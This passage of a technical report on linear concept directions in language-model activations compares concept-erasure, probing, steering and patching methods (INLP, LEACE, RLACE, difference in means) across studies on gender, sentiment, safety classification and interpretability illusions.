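Ravfogel and colleagues tested their method on gender in GloVe word vectors. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from word vectors by deleting the main directions among differences such as "he" minus "she". As Ravfogel and colleagues recount, Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that such methods only hide the bias. Stereotypically female words still lay close to each other, as did stereotypically male ones, so a word's neighbours still indicated its stereotypical gender.

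Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words at each end of the "he" minus "she" direction and labelled them male-biased and female-biased. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly because a single direction defined the labels. They then removed ten hand-picked difference directions from the word vectors, including this one. Every word now had the same score on the direction that defined the labels, yet a new linear classifier was still 80.7% accurate. The other coordinates correlate with the deleted score well enough to replace much of it.

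Removing ten directions found by INLP worked better, leaving accuracy at 54.4%. After 35 rounds, linear classifiers reached only 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered the labels with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, also nonlinear, did no better than chance. The link that Gonen and Goldberg had pointed to between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours also remained. For names of professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

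Ravfogel and colleagues infer from the number of INLP rounds that dozens to hundreds of directions span the "gender subspace". Many directions do help to predict gender, but the number of rounds is a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. In the two-dimensional example, the classes differ along only one axis, yet INLP needs two rounds, and the second removes the only remaining dimension.

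*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments, removing the difference in means once. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. The contrast is larger for concepts with many classes. *LEACE* (2023) reports that, for 18 parts of speech, its own method deleted 17 dimensions of BERT's activations, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and classifiers still did better than guessing.

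### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why one removal can be enough. Its main theorem is that no linear predictor can have a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The theorem holds for every convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. A loss is convex if its graph against the score curves upwards or is straight.

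One half of the proof replaces each example's score with the average score of its class. With a convex loss, this never increases the average loss, because the loss at the average score is never higher than the average of the losses. If the classes have equal mean activations, their average scores are also equal, so every example gets the same score after the replacement.

In logistic regression on two equally large classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −¼(μ₊ − μ₋) when all weights are zero, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Unless the means are equal, a small step in the direction μ₊ − μ₋ therefore lowers the loss.

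Removing the difference in means makes the class means equal, so it satisfies the theorem. LEACE achieves the same result while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes/no concept with δ = μ₊ − μ₋ and overall mean μ, its formula reduces to

h_new = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE computes the score along the discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹δ, but subtracts a multiple of the difference in means, δ. In the two-dimensional example, it replaces the first coordinate (measured from its mean) with 0.8 times the second, which is the best estimate of the first coordinate's noise. Plain removal sets the first coordinate to a constant. The average squared change is 1.36 with LEACE and 2 with plain removal from centred data, and a linear probe has 50% accuracy after either.

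The abstract of *LEACE* says that the method prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but the theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose 90% of positives score 1 and 10% score −9, while 90% of negatives score −1 and 10% score 9. Both classes have a mean of 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. Yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the examples correctly, and the AUC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the class means are equal.

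The guarantee also holds only for the data set as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier may fail to recover gender from all the biographies together but still recover it from the nurses' biographies alone.

### Three evaluations of the same directions

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project from an AI alignment training programme, compared classification, steering and removal for one concept in Llama-2-7b-chat. The Utility data set consists of pairs of short scenarios, labelled by which is more pleasant. In one pair, someone forgets a virus-proof mask when visiting a nursing home in one scenario and a pet store in the other, and the pet store scenario is labelled more pleasant. The labels are relative, so neither scenario has to be pleasant.

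The project put each scenario into a prompt that asked the model to consider the amount of happiness in the scenario. It then standardised the activations at every layer and fitted directions on half of about 13,700 training examples. Besides the difference in means and logistic regression, it tried k-means, the first principal component of the activations, the first principal component of the pair differences, and the difference from a single pair, "Love" minus "Hate".

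On about 4,800 test examples, the researchers subtracted one scenario's activations from the other's and checked whether the difference scored above zero. Logistic regression reached about 83% accuracy, and "Love" minus "Hate", which used no training data, reached about 78%. Random directions reached about 60% in the later layers. With so many examples, choosing the sign of a random direction would add less than one percentage point to chance accuracy, so the random directions picked up some of the difference between scenarios. All these figures are for choices within a pair, which are easier than judging a single scenario against a fixed threshold.

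At layer 15, most of the directions had high cosine similarities with each other. The exception was the direction found by logistic regression, which had the highest accuracy but a low similarity with all the others.

The researchers tested steering by having the model continue the first part of 500 test scenarios, once with a multiple of the direction added to the activations and once with it subtracted. They then used a separate sentiment classifier to compare the two continuations. Most directions shifted sentiment as intended, with the best results in the middle layers, but directions found by logistic regression did significantly worse than the others in later layers. In one scenario, which began "I decided to search my couch cushions", the narrator found a $20 bill with positive steering and crumpled receipts with negative steering.

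The project deleted each direction and trained a new classifier on the half of the training data it had not used to find that direction. Removing the logistic regression direction or "Love" minus "Hate" made no visible difference to the new classifier. Removing the k-means direction or the first principal component had an effect only on the test data. Removing the difference in means or the first principal component of the pair differences erased much of the information, as did LEACE.

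The project rightly concludes that removal is an important stress test, because it separates directions that look alike in the other two evaluations. But we learn little about Llama-2 from the success of the difference in means. The theorem in *LEACE* shows that, for any yes/no concept in any model, removing the exact difference in means prevents logistic regression from detecting the concept. This would happen even if the model spread pleasantness over fifty separate features, because the difference in means would be the sum of their contributions and removing it would cancel them all. The result therefore can't show that the concept has a single dimension, or that the direction is "necessary for the model's understanding of the concept", as the project proposes.

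The separate training data matters for the same reason. When the researchers trained the new classifier on the examples used to compute the difference in means, its accuracy was about 50%. This was almost inevitable, because removal had made the means of those examples equal. On the other half of the data, accuracy was above 50% even for LEACE, because means estimated from a sample differ from the true ones.

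### Why removing a classifier's direction changes so little

A direction can classify 83% of the pairs correctly and yet be dispensable, because two classes that separate well along one direction usually separate nearly as well along many others. Details such as the penalty and a few borderline examples determine which of these directions the classifier picks, and deleting that one leaves the rest.

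The Utility project suggests, in the discussion below it, that logistic regression relies on spurious correlations that help with classification but don't affect later layers. Noise cancellation would produce the same pattern without any spurious correlation, because a trained classifier tilts away from the difference in means to cancel shared noise. Removing the classifier's direction therefore leaves much of that difference in place. In the study of contradictory instructions, the plain and corrected differences in means had an average cosine similarity of 0.02. Removing a direction at that angle leaves more than 99.9% of the distance between the class means.

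Errors in the direction harm removal far more than classification. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions and projecting onto the difference in means gives a d′ of 3. Projecting onto a direction whose cosine similarity with the difference in means is c gives a d′ of 3c, and removing that direction leaves a d′ of 3√(1 − c²).

| Cosine similarity with the difference in means | Accuracy along the direction | Accuracy of a new probe after removal |
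|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 92% | 68% |
| 0.71 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 90% |

At a cosine similarity of 0.71 (an angle of 45 degrees), the direction classifies fairly well, and so does whatever remains after it is removed. "Love" minus "Hate" may be an example.

In classification, the direction that predicts a concept best is generally not the one whose removal hurts prediction most. The two are the same for variance, since the first principal component captures the most variance and deleting it removes the most. RLACE, another removal method, looks directly for the direction whose removal hurts prediction most by training the removal and a classifier against each other. In a test on gender in BERT's activations, *LEACE* found that RLACE brought accuracy close to chance with a small change to the activations, while INLP did not.

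### Whether another sample gives the same direction

If many directions separate the examples, fitting on two different samples may well give two different directions. To measure split-half agreement, the researcher divides the data into two halves, fits a direction on each and computes the cosine similarity between the two directions.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of the sentiment direction in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, four pairs on each of 25 topics, and each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed one. They used ten topics to choose a layer and divided the other fifteen into halves in 100 different ways, keeping each topic's pairs together. The table gives the range over four models, three from the Gemma 4 family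 and AfroLlama, with activations read at the last token.

| Language | Agreement, difference in means | Agreement, logistic regression | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 0.40–0.68 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 0.15–0.33 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | −0.02–0.18 | 62.5–74% |

Said and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction doesn't imply a consistent direction. Their English probes classified nearly every message correctly, but logistic regression directions fitted on two halves of the topics had a similarity of only 0.40 to 0.68. The lowest agreement for the difference in means, 0.10, came from the smallest Gemma model on Yoruba. This is a weaker illustration, because a probe there was only 62.5% accurate, and accuracy and agreement both fall from English to Yoruba.

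Low agreement between the two halves may only mean that there are too few examples. If the errors in the halves are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how agreement grows with the amount of data. By this formula, raising agreement from 0.10 to 0.90 would take about 80 times as many examples, or some 2,400 pairs per half instead of 30. Said and colleagues use the formula for another purpose and warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations. The starting value of 0.10 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30.

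High agreement between the two halves of the data shows that the sample was large enough to estimate the difference in means reliably, but it doesn't prove that the concept lies along a single dimension. As the sample grows, both halves' estimates approach the true difference, so agreement approaches 1 for any concept whose class means differ, however many dimensions the concept occupies.

In one case, the most reproducible direction for Yoruba sentiment was a measure of sentence length. When Said and colleagues averaged AfroLlama's activations over all tokens of the Yoruba messages, the layer with the highest agreement reached 0.94 on the selection topics. They also computed a length direction, from the pairs with more words than the median to those with fewer. Its absolute cosine similarity with the "sentiment" direction was 0.997. Their rule excluded any layer where this overlap was 0.15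 or more. No layer of AfroLlama passed, so they reported no result for that combination.

### A single direction for safe and unsafe prompts

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent claim that a concept lies along one direction, in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They tested four text encoders and four small language models with up to 3 billion parameters on prompts labelled safe or unsafe. For each data set, they used 500 examples to fit a linear discriminant direction at every layer and 100 more to choose a layer. They then trained a logistic regression probe and a linear support vector machine at that layer.

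The probes did well. The table compares the average F1 of the two probes on Llama-3.2-3B with the best of the dedicated safety classifiers they tested:

| Data set | Probe | Best safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Private messages on social media | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Prompt injection | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on examples from each data set. The margin on ToxiGen is also smaller than it looks, since labelling every text "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts are toxic. Still, a probe is a useful filter when it needs only 500 examples and one pass through a small model.

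The experiments didn't fully test whether the concept lies along a single direction. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each domain and each of 16 other languages because they reasoned that what counts as unsafe depends on the context. They didn't compare these directions or try one domain's direction on another domain. They found that each data set has a direction that separates its two classes, which is true of any yes/no concept that a linear probe classifies successfully. They also didn't test how much of the concept a new probe could recover after the direction was removed.

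For some domains, the individual words in the prompts may explain the separation. In BERT, the AUC for prompts about education was already 0.97 before the first layer, where each token's vector is still independent of the other tokens, and it was no higher in later layers.

Ermellino and colleagues present a further experiment as causal evidence, but it tests only the probe's arithmetic, not the model's behaviour. They took prompts that a probe had correctly classified as unsafe, subtracted α times the probe's unit direction from the activations, and fed the result back into the same probe without passing it on to the rest of the model. Nearly all the verdicts flipped to "safe" when α was below 4, while random directions had almost no effect. Subtracting the probe's direction lowers its output by exactly α times the length of its weight vector, so every verdict must flip once α is large enough.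 A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so subtracting it hardly changes the output.

They also acknowledge that a single direction does not fully capture subtle, context-dependent harm. Testing whether more directions would help requires a nonlinear classifier. A linear classifier given two directions still classifies along a single direction, because a weighted sum of the two scores is the score along a third direction.

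Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, made such a comparison with recursive feature machines. This method fits a nonlinear predictor, works out which directions in the activations affect its output most, and refits it with those directions weighted more heavily. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared it with linear and logistic regression, each at its best single layer, on four tests about hallucination, meaning invented content:

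| Test | Nonlinear | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild (six categories) | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

The nonlinear method does clearly better only on the general test. It does slightly worse on the first test, and its lead over linear regression on the last two is well within the reported variation of 3 to 6 points. For these concepts, one direction captures most, and sometimes all, of what the nonlinear method can detect at a single layer.

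### How to read a failed test

Sometimes no direction separates the classes well. The concept may be missing from the activations, or the model may represent it in a form that the test can't detect.

In the earlier Othello example, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", but 99% with "mine" and "yours", defined relative to the player to move. Lee and colleagues note that one could easily have mistaken the first result for evidence of a nonlinear representation.

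The first test can fail if the effect of a disc's colour changes sign with the player to move, like the vector e in the earlier model of two conditions. Suppose the model adds v to its activation for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −v for one that belongs to the opponent. If black's and white's turns are equally common, these contributions cancel on average for each colour, so neither the difference in means nor logistic regression finds a direction that separates the colours. On black's turns alone, v separates them perfectly, and on white's turns it does so with the sign reversed. Splitting the data by a variable that might interact with the concept can therefore reveal a direction that the first test missed.

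A single threshold can also fail because of the shape of a representation. If a model places the days of the week in order on a circle, a straight cut can separate only groups of adjacent days. It can separate the weekend from the other days, but for Monday, Wednesday and Friday the best cut classifies only five of the seven days correctly. Of the 128 ways to divide seven days into two labelled groups, a straight cut can produce 44, which matches Cover's formula for seven points in a plane. Scores along two directions, with a curved or many-sided boundary, would be enough to separate any of the groups.

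Lee and colleagues list other shapes that studies have found, such as a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition and, in an older type of network, concentric layers for a token's position in the sequence.

Two classes may also have the same mean but differ in spread. Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The AUC is 0.5, and the best single threshold is 62% accurate. Two thresholds, one on each side of zero, raise the accuracy to 74%. If the classes differ this way in ten independent dimensions, the distance from the centre separates them with 99% accuracy. LEACE would not remove this information, because the means are already equal.

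In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared how GPT-OSS-20B and BERT represent 100 hateful and 100 other tweets about the 2020 US election. In the models' last layers, the average cosine distance between the classes was only 1.012 times the distance within them. The difference in spread was not reliable either, with p-values of 0.025 and 0.130. Ponde et al. describe the means of the two classes as nearly indistinguishable.

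A single direction can still separate two classes well when the ratio of between-class to within-class distance is this close to 1. When activations have about the same length, cosine distance is roughly proportional to squared Euclidean distance. If the activations vary equally in 375 dimensions, two classes with a d′ of 3 along one of them have a ratio of 1.012, yet a threshold on that direction is 93% accurate. The ratio is so small because distance includes the noise from every dimension, most of which a linear probe can filter out. Ponde and colleagues say that a lack of separation doesn't make classification impossible. A linear probe tested on held-out data would have been a more direct test.

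Researchers can also check whether a model encodes the information by looking at its answers. Lee and colleagues cite work on linear maps from the activation at a subject, such as a country, to the activation for a related object, such as its capital. The maps worked well for countries and capitals but poorly for companies and their chief executives, although the model had learned both relations well. A researcher who used only the linear test might have concluded that the model didn't encode who ran the companies.

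If the model's answers and a nonlinear probe show no sign of the concept either, it becomes more plausible that the model lacks the concept, but these tests can't prove it. *LEACE* points out that a network could, in the worst case, encrypt information so that no feasible classifier could decode it.

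## Whether the model uses the direction

A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on whether any later layer uses the same information, so only an intervention can test a claim about use.

### Information that can be read but isn't used

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained an older type of network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe trained to tell past from present in the network's sentence vectors was 82.8% accurate. A probe was 82.9% accurate on the vectors of a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

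Most of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the network started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained a network to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Their probes were small neural networks, but a linear probe can also detect information that the task doesn't require.

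In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property it encodes. They removed the property from BERT's last layer with INLP, which removes the directions found by successive classifiers, and measured how often BERT's word-prediction layer still identified the word at each position. Before removal, it was right 94% of the time because the word was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

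| Property removed | Linear probe before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

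A probe could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is almost no evidence that BERT uses them, because removing them meant removing 738 directions from activations with only 768 coordinates, and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information BERT needs.

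Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. But they compared only six properties, and a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so their test was unlikely to detect one. Phrase boundaries also mattered slightly when the word was masked, as in BERT's training. Removing phrase-boundary information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

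INLP is imprecise for this purpose because it removes so many directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with removing the difference in means and with LEACE. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model's main task more than INLP did, so the INLP result was no evidence that the model used the property. Removing random directions did not hurt the task more than either of the other two methods, which are more precise.

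### Three ways to change a score

Patching, removal and steering all change the score w·h at one layer, and the later layers then run as usual. Researchers usually measure the change in the log odds of two answers, such as "her" and "his". The interventions differ only in the new score, as the three-coordinate example shows, where "queen" scores 2.0 and "king" 0.2:

| Intervention | New score | Score of "queen" afterwards |
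|---|---|---|
| Patching | the score of another input | 0.2, if the other input is "king" |
| Removal | the same constant for every input | 0, if the constant is zero |
| Steering | the old score plus a chosen amount α | −1.0, if α is −3 |

Removal sets every score to the same constant, and the choice of constant affects the result. If the natural scores all lie between 50 and 60, setting them to zero produces activations that the model never computes by itself, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the concept. Setting every score to the average or median avoids this.

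Patching and steering test whether changing the score along a direction is enough to change the behaviour (sufficiency). Removal tests whether the behaviour fails without the information in that score (necessity). A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model stores gender along two directions and outputs "her" if either score is above 1. Raising one score in a text about a man produces "her", but removing one score from a text about a woman does not change the output. If the model instead outputs "her" only when both scores are above 1, removing either score prevents "her", but raising only one in a text about a man has no effect.

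Steering is a weaker test of sufficiency than patching because the researcher chooses α, whereas in patching two real inputs determine the size of the change. If the model uses a direction u, adding αw raises the score along u by α times the cosine similarity between w and u. With a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 10w raises that score as much as adding 2u. Successful steering with a large α therefore shows little more than that w has some component along a direction the model uses. In the Utility study, for instance, most directions steered sentiment as intended, though the effects of removing them varied widely.

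### Gender in GPT-J

Fabien Roger, writing for the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, turned the claim that a direction encodes a concept into an equation that patching can test. In this report's notation, the claim is that the activation at some layer splits into two parts,

h(x) = c(x)·w + r(x),

where the number c(x) depends only on the concept and r(x), which is perpendicular to w, depends only on everything else about the input x. Strictly, the equation needs to hold only for information that later layers use.

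Now take two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If the claim is true, r is the same for both, so giving the second input the first one's score makes their activations identical. The model must then produce the same output for both, including the same probability of "pink". Any shortfall counts against the direction, provided the two inputs differ in nothing else. Roger measured success on a logarithmic scale. If "pink" has a probability of 1 in 100 after the first input and 1 in 10,000 after the second, a patch that raises the second probability to 1 in 1,000 is 50% successful.

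He fitted directions at five layers of GPT-J on simple sentences that begin with "She took" or "He took" and continue with "her" or "his". Under patching, directions from ordinary probes did almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". The direction from RLACE, a removal method, did much better. It also worked on harder sentences, such as those about favourite colours, and to some extent on French ones, although the fitting sentences were all in English.

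Geometry explains how a direction can detect a concept well but work poorly for patching. Suppose two activations differ by a vector of length 1 along u, the direction the model uses, and w has a cosine similarity of c with u. Their scores along w then differ by c, so patching moves the activation a distance c along w, which is only c² along u. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, patching makes a quarter of the intended change, and the rest of the movement is perpendicular to u. But a direction at that angle can be 77% accurate as a detector if the best direction is 93% accurate. This may be why Tigges and colleagues' logistic regression direction detected sentiment so well but flipped so few verdicts.

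Roger also used patching to find a direction. His method, causal direction extraction, adjusts w by gradient descent until the patched model's next-token probabilities match those for the other input as closely as possible. This direction did slightly better than RLACE's and transferred to the harder sentences and to French. The transfer is more informative than the small lead over RLACE, because the method optimises the quantity that the test measures. After the seventh layer, the other methods' directions were more successful the higher their cosine similarity to this one, which is weak evidence that the model has one main gender direction in those layers.

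A direction that captured everything in the activation would also score 100%, because the score doesn't fall when a direction carries information beyond the concept. To check for this, Roger patched along the gender direction in sentences about politics and about facts, where patching should have had no effect. The method worked less well for other concepts. It largely failed for Republican versus Democrat, for which he had written only a third as many sentences, and partly succeeded for the presence of false facts in a prompt.

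He later added a note saying he was less excited about the technique, for two reasons. It worked much less well on ordinary web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, whereas removing the difference in means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

The equation helps explain why the difference in means succeeds. If it holds, the activations of every matched pair differ by a multiple of w, so averaging those differences gives the direction of w without optimisation. Optimising on a few sentence patterns can find a direction that works only for those patterns.

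### Does better separation mean better steering?

Steering by adding the difference in means to an activation might work best for concepts that separate well along that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and views. One example is whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

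For each behaviour, the study took 250 questions and ran each twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the other letter. The steering vector s was the average difference between the two activations at layer 13. The study then added s to the activations on 500 new questions and recorded how the log odds of the two answers changed.

Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours with a higher d′ along the difference in means had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect.

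Agreement between individual pairs also predicted how well steering worked. The difference within a pair was on average about twice as long as s for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The average, s, is shorter because the parts of the differences that point in other directions cancel. If all the differences are about equally long, these ratios imply an average cosine similarity with s of about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest, where s therefore describes hardly any single question well.

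Separation along a trained classifier's direction was a poorer guide to steering success. Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression separated the two classes with little overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer. The d′ values along the logistic regression direction correlated with those along the difference in means. The values along the discriminant direction had no significant correlation with those along the difference in means, and they hardly changed from the easier to the harder behaviours. The study concludes that separation predicts steering success whichever direction one uses, but its results for the discriminant direction don't support this.

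One reason is that the classifiers had too little data. The study trained each one on 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 coordinates, and measured separation on those same activations. By Cover's function-counting theorem, a direction can separate so few points however they are labelled, so the lack of overlap is not evidence about the behaviour. Measuring separation on held-out activations would have given a fairer comparison.

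The other reason would remain even with unlimited data. A trained classifier can subtract shared noise, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, but steering only adds the same vector to every activation, and later layers respond to the result as they normally would. A high d′ along the difference in means shows that the shift is large compared with the natural spread of scores in that direction. Along the classifier's direction, it shows only that some weighted sum of coordinates predicts the answer, and the later layers may never compute that sum.

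A probe applied to the steered activations would detect the behaviour even where the model's answers had barely changed. Adding the difference in means to the activations of the negative examples moves their average exactly onto that of the positive examples, so the two groups have the same average score along every direction, including the probe's.

The correlation doesn't show that separation causes steering to work. The study suggests that both may depend on whether the model represents a behaviour along a consistent direction. It covers only one model, one layer and multiple-choice answers.

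### Does anything else change?

Steering can change several other concepts along with the target. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used artificial sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment, and domain (such as news or science).

The concepts looked well separated on the usual measures. A linear probe for each value of a concept, such as past tense, was accurate on that value and at chance on the other concepts. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Most of these features were informative about only one concept.

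Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each value and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They measured the effect with probes on the model's last layer. They defined a feature's selectivity as its effect on the target divided by the sum of its effects on all values of the other three concepts.

| Type of autoencoder | Mean selectivity, Pythia-70M | Mean selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
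|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine unrelated values, so each moves roughly 0.4 times as much as the target. The concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data the table covers, so correlated examples can't explain the side effects. Some features were much more selective than the average, with the best scoring above 1.

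Steering two features at once almost always changed the log odds by nearly the same amount as steering each one separately and adding the results. This doesn't show that the features are independent. If a concept's log odds change by g·s when we add a vector s, where g is a fixed vector for that concept, the effects of any two vectors add up. A vector leaves the concept's log odds unchanged only if it is perpendicular to g.

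The experiment steered autoencoder features rather than probe directions, and at a strength far above their normal range, which may have exaggerated the side effects. Still, a researcher who steers along a probe direction can't infer from the probe's selectivity that only the target will change. The researcher can check this by measuring several other concepts in the output, as Roger did with politics and facts.

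### Dormant pathways

Patching can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. The network computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output is x. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

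Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third value unchanged. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input. The difference between the inputs came from the first value, but the patch changed the output through the second. The input 5 produces the same score along the direction, but the network never computes (3, 2, 1) without a patch, so keeping scores within their natural range doesn't ensure that activations stay within theirs.

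Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model is told that Mary and John went to a shop and that John then gave some milk to someone, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that it uses the order of the names to do this. The researchers trained two separate directions to transfer this order between sentences, both at the last token. One was in the activation after layer 8. The other was in the hidden values of layer 8's MLP, a sublayer that processes each token separately and had seemed unimportant for this task. The figures show what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

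| What the patch replaced | MLP hidden values | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction trained for that place | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, replacing all the hidden values slightly helped the model find the right name, but replacing them along one direction removed nearly half its preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers deleted the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. At least three quarters of the dimensions of these hidden values have no influence, which leaves plenty of room for directions that combine a part with influence and a part without. The direction in the full activation passed the same check, and the researchers consider patching there less prone to the illusion. This is reassuring for the threshold test, which normally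 uses full activations.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They think these effects reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also apply the check to the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they delete its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a good direction.

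We get 1.8 only if we leave the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 again, but the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the directions' roles.

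The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues note that patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, and call this a failure to find any relevant structure. The other group replies that several components contribute to the answer. They argue that the direction matters because patching it consistently removes half of the model's preference, even if that alone rarely flips the answer. The strongest evidence for a problem is that a direction inside the MLP had a large effect, while the MLP as a whole had almost none.

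### When one direction does more than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching one direction can change the output more than replacing the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and g the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the activation. For small changes, replacing the whole activation changes the output by g·Δ, and patching only along the direction w changes it by (g·w)(w·Δ). Summing the second expression over a full set of perpendicular directions gives g·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the other directions together change the output the opposite way.

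In the small copying network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching the third value raises it by 4, so the three effects sum to 4. The first two normally cancel, but patching only one of them leaves its effect uncancelled.

A training method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. Distributed alignment search, which did best in Tigges and colleagues' patching tests, is usually trained this way. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that its sentiment direction scored 109.8% on a measure where replacing the whole activation scores 100%. In their own test on film reviews, patching along a direction trained on the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole activation. When they trained the direction to match the full replacement's effect instead of maximising its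 own, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same across fourteen models.

A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so its effect is a reference for any patch along a direction at the same place. Computing a difference in means or training an ordinary probe doesn't use the effect of patching, so neither method has this bias.

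### When the model makes up for a removal

Removal has the opposite weakness, because it can leave the output unchanged even when the model normally uses the direction. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that later parts of a language model can compensate when an earlier part is disabled. These backup components contribute little in a normal run. The output can also stay the same because the model stores the information along a second direction, as in the gender example with two scores.

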